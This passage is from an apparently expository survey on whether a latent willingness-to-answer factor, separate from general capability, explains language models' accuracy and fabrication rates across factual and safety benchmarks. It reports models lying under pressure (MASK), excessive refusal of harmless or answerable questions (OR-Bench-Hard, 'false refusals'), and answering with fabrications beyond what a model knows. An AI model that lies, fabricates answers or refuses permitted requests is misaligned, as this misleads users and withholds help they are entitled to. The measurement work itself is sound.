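where x is a model's score on some measure, f is its position on the latent factor, λ is the measure's loading, and e is whatever is specific to that measure. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings:

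r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

A single test gives only two scores that can vary freely, accuracy and the fabrication rate, and their one correlation can't determine both of their loadings on the common factor. If the correlation is 0.48, for example, loadings of 0.69 and 0.69 fit perfectly, but so do 0.96 and 0.50. Adding the abstention rate doesn't help, because the other two scores already determine it.

Three tests are enough to solve for each test's loading on a single factor. Suppose the fabrication rates on tests 1, 2 and 3 have correlations r₁₂ = 0.56, r₁₃ = 0.48 and r₂₃ = 0.42. If λ₁ is the loading of test 1, then λ₁² = r₁₂·r₁₃/r₂₃ = 0.64, so the three loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. However, solving for three loadings uses all three correlations, leaving none to check whether a single factor describes the data well. Four tests give six correlations for four loadings, and the two extra correlations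 make it possible to test the model.

The answer-propensity hypothesis needs at least two factors, since knowledge also affects the scores. Accuracy and fabrication from three tests make six scores and 15 correlations. A two-factor model uses up 11 of these. The two scores from each test are also linked by their fixed total, and accounting for these links uses up three more, leaving one correlation to test the model. With four tests, nine are left. Even with enough correlations, reliable estimates require scores from many language models.

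### Rotation and bipolar factors

A two-factor model is also ambiguous because an analyst can rotate the axes through any angle, which changes the loadings but not the correlations they predict. The table gives a hypothetical example in which the loadings are the same on every test.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 after a 45° rotation | Factor 2 after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
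| Fabrication rate | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

Before rotation, Factor 1 looks like answer propensity because it raises both accuracy and fabrication scores. Factor 2 is bipolar, meaning that some scores load on it positively and others negatively. A model at its positive end has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so "knowledge" would be a natural name for it. The direction is arbitrary, so an analyst could flip the signs of both loadings and call it "ignorance". A factor for answer propensity can also be bipolar if the data include abstention rates.

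After rotation, there seems to be one trait for getting things right and another for getting things wrong, with little connection between them. The rotated and unrotated solutions both imply a correlation of 0.24 between accuracy on one test and fabrication on another. Varimax, a common rotation method, favors solutions in which each score loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest, so here it would produce the rotated solution and hide the shared willingness to answer. Other methods let the factors correlate, in which case each kind of score could load only on its own factor, at 0.86, with a correlation of 0.32 between the factors.

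These descriptions fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires additional measures whose meaning is clearer. Accuracy when a model must answer every question should depend on knowledge and hardly at all on willingness. How often a model attempts questions that have no answer, or answers almost nobody could know, should depend mostly on willingness, although a model that is good at recognizing such questions will also attempt fewer of them. An analyst can rotate the axes to line up with these measures and see where ordinary accuracy and fabrication scores fall. The same caution applies when researchers name the factors they find in safety tests.

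### When too little and too much both fail

In all of these models, a higher level of a trait always makes the outcome more likely. This suits ability, but the same willingness to answer can be too low for one question and too high for another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurement model in which each question has an interval of suitable levels, and success becomes unlikely outside it. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model picks the 1% chance and an overly cautious one takes the $10, so both fail.

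For a model with propensity ω and a question whose interval runs from l to u, the chance of success is

P(success) = C·L(s(ω − l))·L(s(u − ω))

The first curve rises as ω passes the lower limit, and the second falls as ω passes the upper limit. The constant C = 1/L(sr)², where r is half the width of the interval, makes the chance of success 1 at the midpoint. The slope, s = s₀ + e^(1/r) − 1, makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals and keeps the chance of success near 50% at either limit. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter logistic model.

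When this measurement model is applied to answer propensity, the same trait can help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose an answerable question requires a propensity of at least −1 and an unanswerable one requires at most 0, both with a slope of 1. A bold model at +2 has a 95% chance of success on the first and 12% on the second. A cautious model at −2 has chances of 27% and 88%. The bold model would therefore be expected to score higher than the cautious one on a test with only answerable questions, and lower on a test with only unanswerable ones.

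Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", a readiness to answer about things the model does not know or is unsure of. For each propensity, they made about 250 multiple-choice questions, which they kept easy so that ability would matter little. GPT-4.1 rated the range of propensity levels suitable for each question on a scale from −3 to +3. They then tested twelve models without a system prompt and with seven prompts, each meant to push the propensity to a different level of the scale.

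The measured level of ultracrepidarianism followed the prompts closely. The correlation was at least 0.89 for eleven of the models and 0.72 for the twelfth, o1, because of one failed estimate. Llama 3.2 stayed below zero even when prompted to be bold. Without a prompt, the models ranged only from −0.71 to 0.64, a small spread compared with what prompting could produce. These results show that the instrument detects deliberate changes in behavior. They are weaker evidence that the unprompted differences are stable traits or would predict abstention on a factual test.

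Bacci and Bartolucci interpret willingness to answer as the opposite of risk aversion when a test penalizes errors. If that held generally for language models, the more ultracrepidarian ones, which more often answer beyond their knowledge, should be less risk-averse. But in the unprompted results, the correlation between ultracrepidarianism and risk aversion across the twelve models is about +0.40, whereas this interpretation predicts a negative correlation. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, and several of the models are closely related.

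To test whether propensities improve prediction, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, each with a passage; half could not be answered from the passage. For each model, prompted to be cautious, neutral or bold, they trained classifiers to predict which questions the model would get right. One classifier used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and another also used the question's ultracrepidarianism interval. They compared the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing).

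| Prompted level | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Bold (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding ultracrepidarianism improved the average by a little under 0.02 at each level. It improved prediction in 18 of the 27 listed combinations of model and prompt and worsened it in 8. The gain is modest for a test on which half the questions require restraint. Because the classifiers learned from ratings of the questions, not from each model's measured propensity, the result shows that knowing how much restraint a question requires helps prediction. It doesn't directly show that a model's willingness to respond on one test carries over to another.

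A second experiment used six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including SAT and LSAT questions. When the classifier was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding three propensities made no clear difference (+0.0015, p = 0.38). On benchmarks left out of training, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with improvements for 10 of 12 models. This gain is better evidence of a general effect, but it can't be attributed to willingness to answer alone because the three propensities were added together.

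The method depends heavily on the interval ratings. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended it to 28 propensities and 8,376 generated questions, and checked whether GPT-5.1 assigned each question the interval its generator had intended. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. Each intended interval extends to one end of the scale, so a question can detect either too much of a propensity or too little, but not both.

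## Comparisons of deployed models on factual questions

A factual test that counts right, wrong and declined answers separately gives an attempt rate for each model. With enough models, an analyst can check whether those that attempt more questions give both more right and more wrong answers, and whether the same models have high attempt rates on different tests.

### Recovering attempt rates from AA-Omniscience

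AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, aiming for facts that only an expert would know. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

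A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" means accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. The hallucination rate is

H = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + declined)

Accuracy, A, and the hallucination rate have different denominators, so they can't be added as shares of one total. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These sum to 142%, which would be impossible if the hallucination rate were wrong answers divided by total answers, as the item describes it.

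Multiplying H by the share of questions a model did not get right gives the fabrication rate, F. Adding accuracy then gives the attempt rate, a:

F = H·(1 − A)

a ≈ A + H·(1 − A)

The second formula is approximate because it ignores partially correct answers. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%) and attempted about 88%.

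The table applies the formulas to four models from the November 2025 launch and two Anthropic models from 2026. The last two columns are the author's calculations, not figures from Artificial Analysis.

| Original AA-Omniscience | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 38% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 67% |
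| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 91% |

The formula's estimates are two to four points below two published attempt rates. Jackson and colleagues put the lowest attempt rate at launch at 42% and the next lowest at 65%. The lowest is almost certainly Haiku's, for which the formula gives 38%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 93.4% for Fable 5.1, and the formula gives 91.0%. Partially correct answers probably explain most of the difference. This error matters little when attempt rates range from 38% to 91%.

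Among the four launch models, those that attempted more questions were wrong more often, and their accuracy was the same or higher. GPT-5 attempted about 21 more questions per hundred than Claude 4.1 Opus, and got 3 more right and 18 more wrong. The two Fable models attempted about as many questions as GPT-5 but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, so differences in knowledge also matter.

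Fable 5.1 attempted 3.6 percentage points more of the AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor, Fable 5. Half of the increase was right answers and half was wrong ones, so the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) did not change. Artificial Analysis links the extra hallucination to the higher attempt rate. The scores don't reflect the Fable models alone, because another Claude model answers when safety filters flag a request. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5.

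### The current version of the test

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores are not comparable with the original version's. Claude Fable 5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, ranks first, second and third on the leaderboard for both accuracy and net score. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

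| Claude Fable 5.2 | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 77% | 64 | 13% | 90% |
| Extra-high effort | 78% | 65 | 13% | 91% |
| Maximum effort | 79% | 67 | 12% | 91% |

The author also calculated the last two columns. Attempt rates barely differ between the three settings, so these rows can't show what happens when a model answers more often.

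Comparing Fable 5.2 with Google's models is more useful. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Neither is in the top three for net score, which is A − H·(1 − A), where A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, so both score at most about 0.64. With H at 0.04, their accuracy is at most roughly 65% and their attempt rate at most roughly 67%, excluding partially correct answers. Their fabrication rates are at most about 4%. Fable 5.2 therefore answers many more questions than either Gemini model, and gets more right and more wrong, as the answer-propensity hypothesis predicts. However, Fable 5.2 may also know more, and three models are far too few to establish a correlation.

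LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Even a model that knows little can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question.

### Correlations across 13 and 25 models

Two other benchmarks give results for every model tested, so correlations can be calculated. For the PreciseWikiQA task in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages ranging from obscure to well known. They tested 13 models, and attempt rates ran from 17% for Llama-3.1-8B to 99% for Mistral-Nemo.

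*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on longer answers. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words on a person, business, painting or other entity chosen at random from the Wikidata database, and for three specific facts about it. One example asks for Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter first compares the reply with the entity's Wikipedia description and classifies the reply as aligned, hallucinated or abstained. An aligned reply describes roughly the right entity, but its details may still be wrong.

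The correlations below are the author's own calculations from the two sets of results. For KGHaluBench, "right" means aligned and "wrong" means hallucinated at this first stage.

| Correlation across models | PreciseWikiQA (13 models) | KGHaluBench (25 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate and share right | +0.34 | +0.61 |
| Attempt rate and share wrong | +0.90 | +0.39 |
| Share right and share wrong | −0.11 | −0.49 |

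On both tests, models that answered more questions tended to give more right answers and more wrong ones. Part of this pattern is true by definition, because the attempt rate is the sum of the shares of right and wrong answers. The last row appears less favorable to the hypothesis, since accuracy and fabrication scores don't rise together on either test.

However, the formula for independent attempt rates and conditional accuracy predicts almost exactly this result. On PreciseWikiQA, the standard deviation is 27 percentage points for attempt rates and 19 for conditional accuracy. With the averages, these figures imply a correlation of about −0.03 between the rates of right and wrong answers. On KGHaluBench, both standard deviations are about 18 points, and the formula gives −0.52. Conditional accuracy varies so much in both groups of models that the correlation would not be positive even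 if willingness to answer had a real effect. The KGHaluBench models with published sizes range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so a wide spread in knowledge is unsurprising.

### Whether attempt rates carry over between tests

The 13 models in HalluLens also took LongWiki, a set of 250 prompts that each require at least a paragraph. Models declined much less often on LongWiki, partly because Bang and colleagues left out the most obscure pages. But their order by refusal rate hardly changed, and by the author's calculation, refusal rates on the two tasks correlate at 0.91.

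Comparing LongWiki attempt rates with PreciseWikiQA scores avoids the automatic link between a test's attempt rate and its own scores. The attempt rates correlate at 0.81 with the share of wrong answers on PreciseWikiQA, but at only 0.33 with the share of right answers. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the most cautious model, the correlation with right answers falls to about 0.05, while the correlation with wrong answers stays above 0.8. Willingness to answer therefore seems to predict fabrication well on these questions and accuracy poorly, if at all.

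Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the ordering of the models, though it could make a model decline on both tasks. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B got only 17% and 13% of the short questions right, yet declined 8% and 14%. The shared method is harder to rule out as an explanation, since both tasks draw on Wikipedia and use the same model to detect refusals.

Four models appear in both HalluLens and KGHaluBench, which use different questions and graders. The two Llama-3.1 models attempted fewer questions than the other two on both tests, although attempt rates differed a great deal between the tests. On HalluLens's PreciseWikiQA task, Llama-3.1-8B attempted 17% of questions and Llama-3.1-405B attempted 43%, compared with 80% for Llama-3.3-70B and 77% for Gemma-2-9B. On KGHaluBench, the rates were 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, 62% for Llama-3.1-405B, 94% for Llama-3.3-70B and 97% for Gemma-2-9B.

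OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a likely exception. It declined 39% of the KGHaluBench questions, and only three other models declined more. Yet Jackson and colleagues single it out for its high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt explicitly encourages abstention. The cause of this contrast is unclear because the versions tested may differ in reasoning effort and the questions differ in format. Still, it suggests that a model's attempt rate on one test can be a poor guide to its attempt rate on another.

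### Pairs of similar models

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are close in size, and 38.80% of each model's KGHaluBench replies aligned with the entity's description. Llama abstained on 31.20% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%. Robertson and colleagues interpret the equal alignment as equal breadth of knowledge and attribute the gap in hallucination to abstention. Both models also got about 52% of the individual facts in their aligned replies wrong.

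The equal alignment scores are weaker evidence of equal knowledge than they seem, because Llama reached 38.80% while answering 69% of the questions and Gemma answered 97%. Llama would probably have identified some of the entities in the questions it declined, so it may have more knowledge than Gemma. The comparison shows that a model that declines more questions can give far fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones, but it isn't evidence that answering more questions raises accuracy.

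Two Llama models tested in HalluLens fit the full hypothesis better. Llama-3.1-70B and the later Llama-3.3-70B are the same size, but the earlier model declined 52% of PreciseWikiQA questions and the later one only 20%. The share of all questions answered correctly rose from 30% to 40%, and the share answered incorrectly rose from 18% to 40%. If the later model also attempted every question the earlier one did, about three in ten of its extra attempts were right. Different training may have changed what the model knows as well as how often it answers.

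A high refusal rate can hide how accurate a model is when it answers. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 52% of its attempts, compared with 19% for Mistral-7B and 15% for Qwen2.5-7B. But it declined 83% of the questions, so its overall accuracy was only 9%, lower than either of theirs. Bang and colleagues call these abstentions "false refusals" because the questions come from Wikipedia, which they assume was in the models' training data. But a model can't always recall a fact it saw in training, so some of these refusals may have been sensible.

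Models with equal attempt rates can still score differently. Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Sonnet both attempted 43% of PreciseWikiQA, but Llama got 32% of all questions right and 12% wrong, while Sonnet got 19% right and 24% wrong. How often they answered can't explain that difference. Llama may have learned more of the relevant facts, or it may be better at selecting which questions to attempt.

### Confounding and the choice of grader

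Comparisons between released models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in knowledge, training and release date. Abstention also depends on knowledge. Bang and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally decline less, and that Llama and Claude models decline more often on obscure topics. Attempt rate and accuracy could therefore correlate because knowledgeable models have more answers to give. None of the three benchmarks checks for this by making models answer the questions they declined.

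Attempt rates also depend on how the grader defines an abstention. AA-Omniscience's instructions include an example in which a model answers that it does not know who devised a philosophical thought experiment, but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the reply "not attempted". An empty reply gets the same mark, so a technical failure can be mistaken for caution. HalluLens counts a reply that disputes the question's premise as an attempt, and it counts an answer its judge cannot verify as a hallucination. KGHaluBench counts deflecting the question as abstaining.

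Graders make mistakes even under clear rules. Bang and colleagues found that HalluLens's judge was 97% accurate at detecting abstentions, while KGHaluBench's first-stage filter matched human judgment only 79% of the time. The filter's error rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but differences of a few points between models on KGHaluBench mean little.

Evaluators also score safety refusals differently, which complicates comparisons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the substitute model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI, another evaluator, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

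## General capability as the rival common factor

If general capability explains how factual scores vary together, stronger models should get more questions right and fewer wrong, and no separate trait of willingness to answer is needed. The main support for this account is that tests of mathematics, coding, science and reading rank language models in much the same order.

### One large factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find the factors behind benchmark scores. It covered 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation. The sample of models was small for so many tasks, and the fit index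 was 0.70, well below the 0.90 that social scientists usually accept.

TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, loaded at about 1.0 on the reasoning factor, so among these models its "truthfulness" score was mostly another measure of reasoning.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests and found one main factor instead of three. They expected four distinct abilities beneath a general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that statistical model produced impossible negative variances. The one that fit had a general factor, which explained 66% of the variation, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Some of that difference may come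 from the narrow choice of tests, none of which involved spatial reasoning.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, one factor explained 75% of the variation, and it was the only factor stronger than random data would produce. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

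*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation) accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, including pairs with the one benchmark that deducts marks for hallucinations, which is almost certainly AA-Omniscience.

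That last result fits the capability account, but it is weak evidence against answer propensity. A score of right answers minus wrong ones equals a(2p − 1), where a is the attempt rate and p is conditional accuracy. If p stays the same, answering more questions raises the score when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. The effects of differences in willingness to answer can therefore largely cancel out across models.

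It is also unclear what the large factor represents. Kearns found that a factor explaining 72% of the shared variation in his data partly tracked model size. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in models' positions on the leading factor. The research group Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested span a wide range of release dates, because models built years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

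### The second component, "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains only about half the variation. The tests are more varied than in the other studies, including vision and video games, and many missing scores had to be estimated. The weights on this component are all positive and fairly similar. A second component is barely larger than random data would produce, and seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight.

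| Benchmark | Task | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
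| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that score highest on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the nickname. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method for giving each model a single capability score, describes the high-scoring profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

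None of the seven benchmarks tests abstention. The four with positive weights could reflect a related trait, since a model that gives up early or stops to ask permission will fail tasks that a more persistent one completes. The negative weights don't rule this out, because the first component's weights are all positive and any component orthogonal to it must have some negative ones. But Epoch AI offers the simpler explanation that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and invested less in advanced mathematics.

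Claudiness could still correlate with abstention. Claude 3 models declined far more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o did, and Claude 4.1 Opus attempted fewer AA-Omniscience questions than GPT-5. If most models in a sample came from Anthropic and OpenAI, an analyst might conclude that a single trait explains both a "Claude-like" benchmark profile and a higher abstention rate. The common cause is more likely the developer, which makes separate decisions about coding and about when a model should decline.

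Epoch AI also suggests two reasons the first component may be so large. A single deep ability could help with everything, or developers could be working on many unrelated abilities at once, so that all the scores rise together. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the general factor could also include changes in how models answer. For example, if developers trained each new generation both to know more and to guess less, the "capability" factor would include some caution.

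### Truthfulness and calibration

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, treating anything below 0.40 as low. For the two calibration measures, they replaced the capability score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average.

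| Safety measure (higher is safer) | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Calibration, by Brier score | +0.96 |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | +0.20 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (echoing the user's views) | −0.67 |
| BBQ bias test, passage settles the question | +0.77 |
| BBQ bias test, passage leaves the question open | −0.37 |

The TruthfulQA result agrees with what Burnell and colleagues found in older models. It provides little evidence about willingness to answer, because this version of the test makes models pick one of several listed answers.

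The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. It averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a root-mean-square calibration error of zero, but in the simplest version of the Brier score, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. More accurate models were only slightly better calibrated by root-mean-square calibration error, which measures calibration alone.

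This counts against a strong form of the capability account, in which greater capability automatically improves a model's decisions about when to answer. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier and calibration on multiple-choice questions is not the same as declining to answer when confidence is low.

The BBQ results come closer to measuring abstention. When a passage leaves the question open, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined. Models with higher capability scores did somewhat worse on these questions, although with 26 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.66 to just above zero. Readiness to choose "can't be determined" was evidently not a simple by-product of capability in this group.

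Later studies support both parts of this picture. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of different capabilities often ranked the models as similarly as tests of the same capability did, as a single general factor would predict. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly, and BBQ accuracy again correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject, so a factor shared by several short-answer factual tests could partly reflect their format.

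*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the correlation between capability and safety among models from the same developer averaged −0.14 for a measure of misaligned behavior and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Models from different developers had different safety scores even when their scores on MMLU and GPQA were similar. Developers' choices can evidently change behavior without changing capability much. The same may be true of abstention, which the study did not measure.

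### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

Factual tests count a wrong answer the same way whether the model was mistaken or contradicted its own belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate these cases. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to assert something false, for instance by asking it to write publicity material. The researchers also ask neutral questions several times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. The model is counted as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and as accurate if the belief matches the facts.

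Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation +0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief count in a model's favor. This makes some very weak models look exceptionally honest.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
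| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 87% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 73% | 82% |
| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 37% | 73% |

The "neither" category resembles abstention on a factual test. By the author's calculation from the published results for 32 models, accuracy correlates at −0.76 with the share of "neither" results, +0.70 with the share of lies and only +0.21 with the share of honest statements. Part of the finding on scale therefore arises because weak models less often combine a stable belief with a definite statement.

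This explanation is incomplete, because the honest share of cases that were either honest or lies also falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.54. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no consistent belief, the correlation between compute and honesty was weaker but still negative. It disappeared under a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

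A later informal analysis of MASK's public leaderboard found that more capable models tended to score higher on honesty. Honesty scores correlated at 0.32 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.58 with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 0.59 with LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. These figures exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its capability. Including it lowers them to 0.15, 0.52 and 0.47. Each comparison covers fewer than 30 entries, and the 95% interval for Humanity's Last Exam includes zero with or without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

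Differences in the samples may explain much of the disagreement. The original study included many small models, some with only about a billion parameters. The correlation between accuracy and lying is +0.70 across all 32 models but −0.37 among the 13 whose accuracy is above 70%. Thirteen models are too few to establish that the relationship reverses, but the difference shows that the correlation can depend on which models are included. Since both analyses use a score that rewards evasion, neither cleanly measures the relationship between capability and honesty.

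### Removing capability from the comparison

One way to distinguish the two accounts is to remove the effect of capability from accuracy and the fabrication rate, then check whether what remains is correlated. If capability is the only common cause, little or no correlation should remain. Any remaining differences in factual knowledge would push the correlation below zero, because greater knowledge usually raises accuracy and lowers fabrication. Under the answer-propensity hypothesis, the remaining correlation should be positive.

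The simplest version uses a partial correlation. With A for accuracy, F for the fabrication rate and C for capability:

r(A, F given C) = [r(A, F) − r(A, C)·r(F, C)] / √[(1 − r(A, C)²)(1 − r(F, C)²)]

Suppose accuracy and fabrication correlate at −0.17, as in one of the earlier hypothetical groups, and that capability correlates at +0.7 with accuracy and −0.6 with fabrication. The partial correlation between accuracy and fabrication, controlling for capability, is then about +0.44. In this example, differences in capability had masked a substantial tendency for the two scores to rise together.

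Researchers have made similar adjustments to capability benchmarks. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu removed the effect of release date, and the first factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that fall is −5 to 33 percentage points, so even 96 configurations may be too few to estimate it precisely.

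Most capability suites can't supply the scores for this test because they report only the percentage correct. Ilić and Gignac scored all 12 of their tests this way. For their question-by-question analysis, Desai and colleagues recorded each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and on some tests they used instructions such as "Respond only with a number" to get as many gradable replies as possible. If every model answers every question, the fabrication rate is 1 − A, and its correlation with accuracy is exactly −1. If some models decline, abstentions and errors both score 0, so the fabrication rate can't be recovered.

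Scoring abstentions as wrong also makes cautious models look less capable than they are. Adjusting for such a score removes some of the difference in willingness to answer along with the difference in capability, and may hide the effect the test is meant to detect.

A sound version of the test would measure capability with tasks that every model has to attempt, and would take accuracy and fabrication from two different factual tests that record abstentions separately. On a single test the two rates are linked, because the more questions a model answers correctly, the fewer it can get wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes results on many capability benchmarks, along with accuracy and hallucination rates from which the fabrication rate can be estimated, but a second factual test covering the same models would still be needed. None of the factor analyses described above made this comparison.

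Even a clearly positive result would leave some doubt, because general capability is an imperfect stand-in for factual knowledge. A model trained heavily for coding, for example, may know relatively few obscure facts. Accuracy on the same kinds of factual questions when models must answer would be a better control, although differences in half-knowledge could still make accuracy and fabrication scores rise together.

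## Factor analyses of safety and alignment tests

Safety benchmarks record refusals, which most capability benchmarks ignore. Factor analyses of safety scores can therefore show whether a model's readiness to respond carries over from one test to another and affects two kinds of score at once. Two 2026 studies factor-analyzed broad sets of safety and alignment tests, and one found three factors while the other found one.

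### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues gave 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models. They fitted a two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark separately to estimate each chat model's "ability" on it. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 chat models with a valid score on every prompt they kept, using a rotation that lets the factors correlate.

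| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
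| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context, in health questions | Text matching | Contextual harm |

A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits the data than one that assumes no correlations, first passed the usual threshold of 0.95 with three factors.

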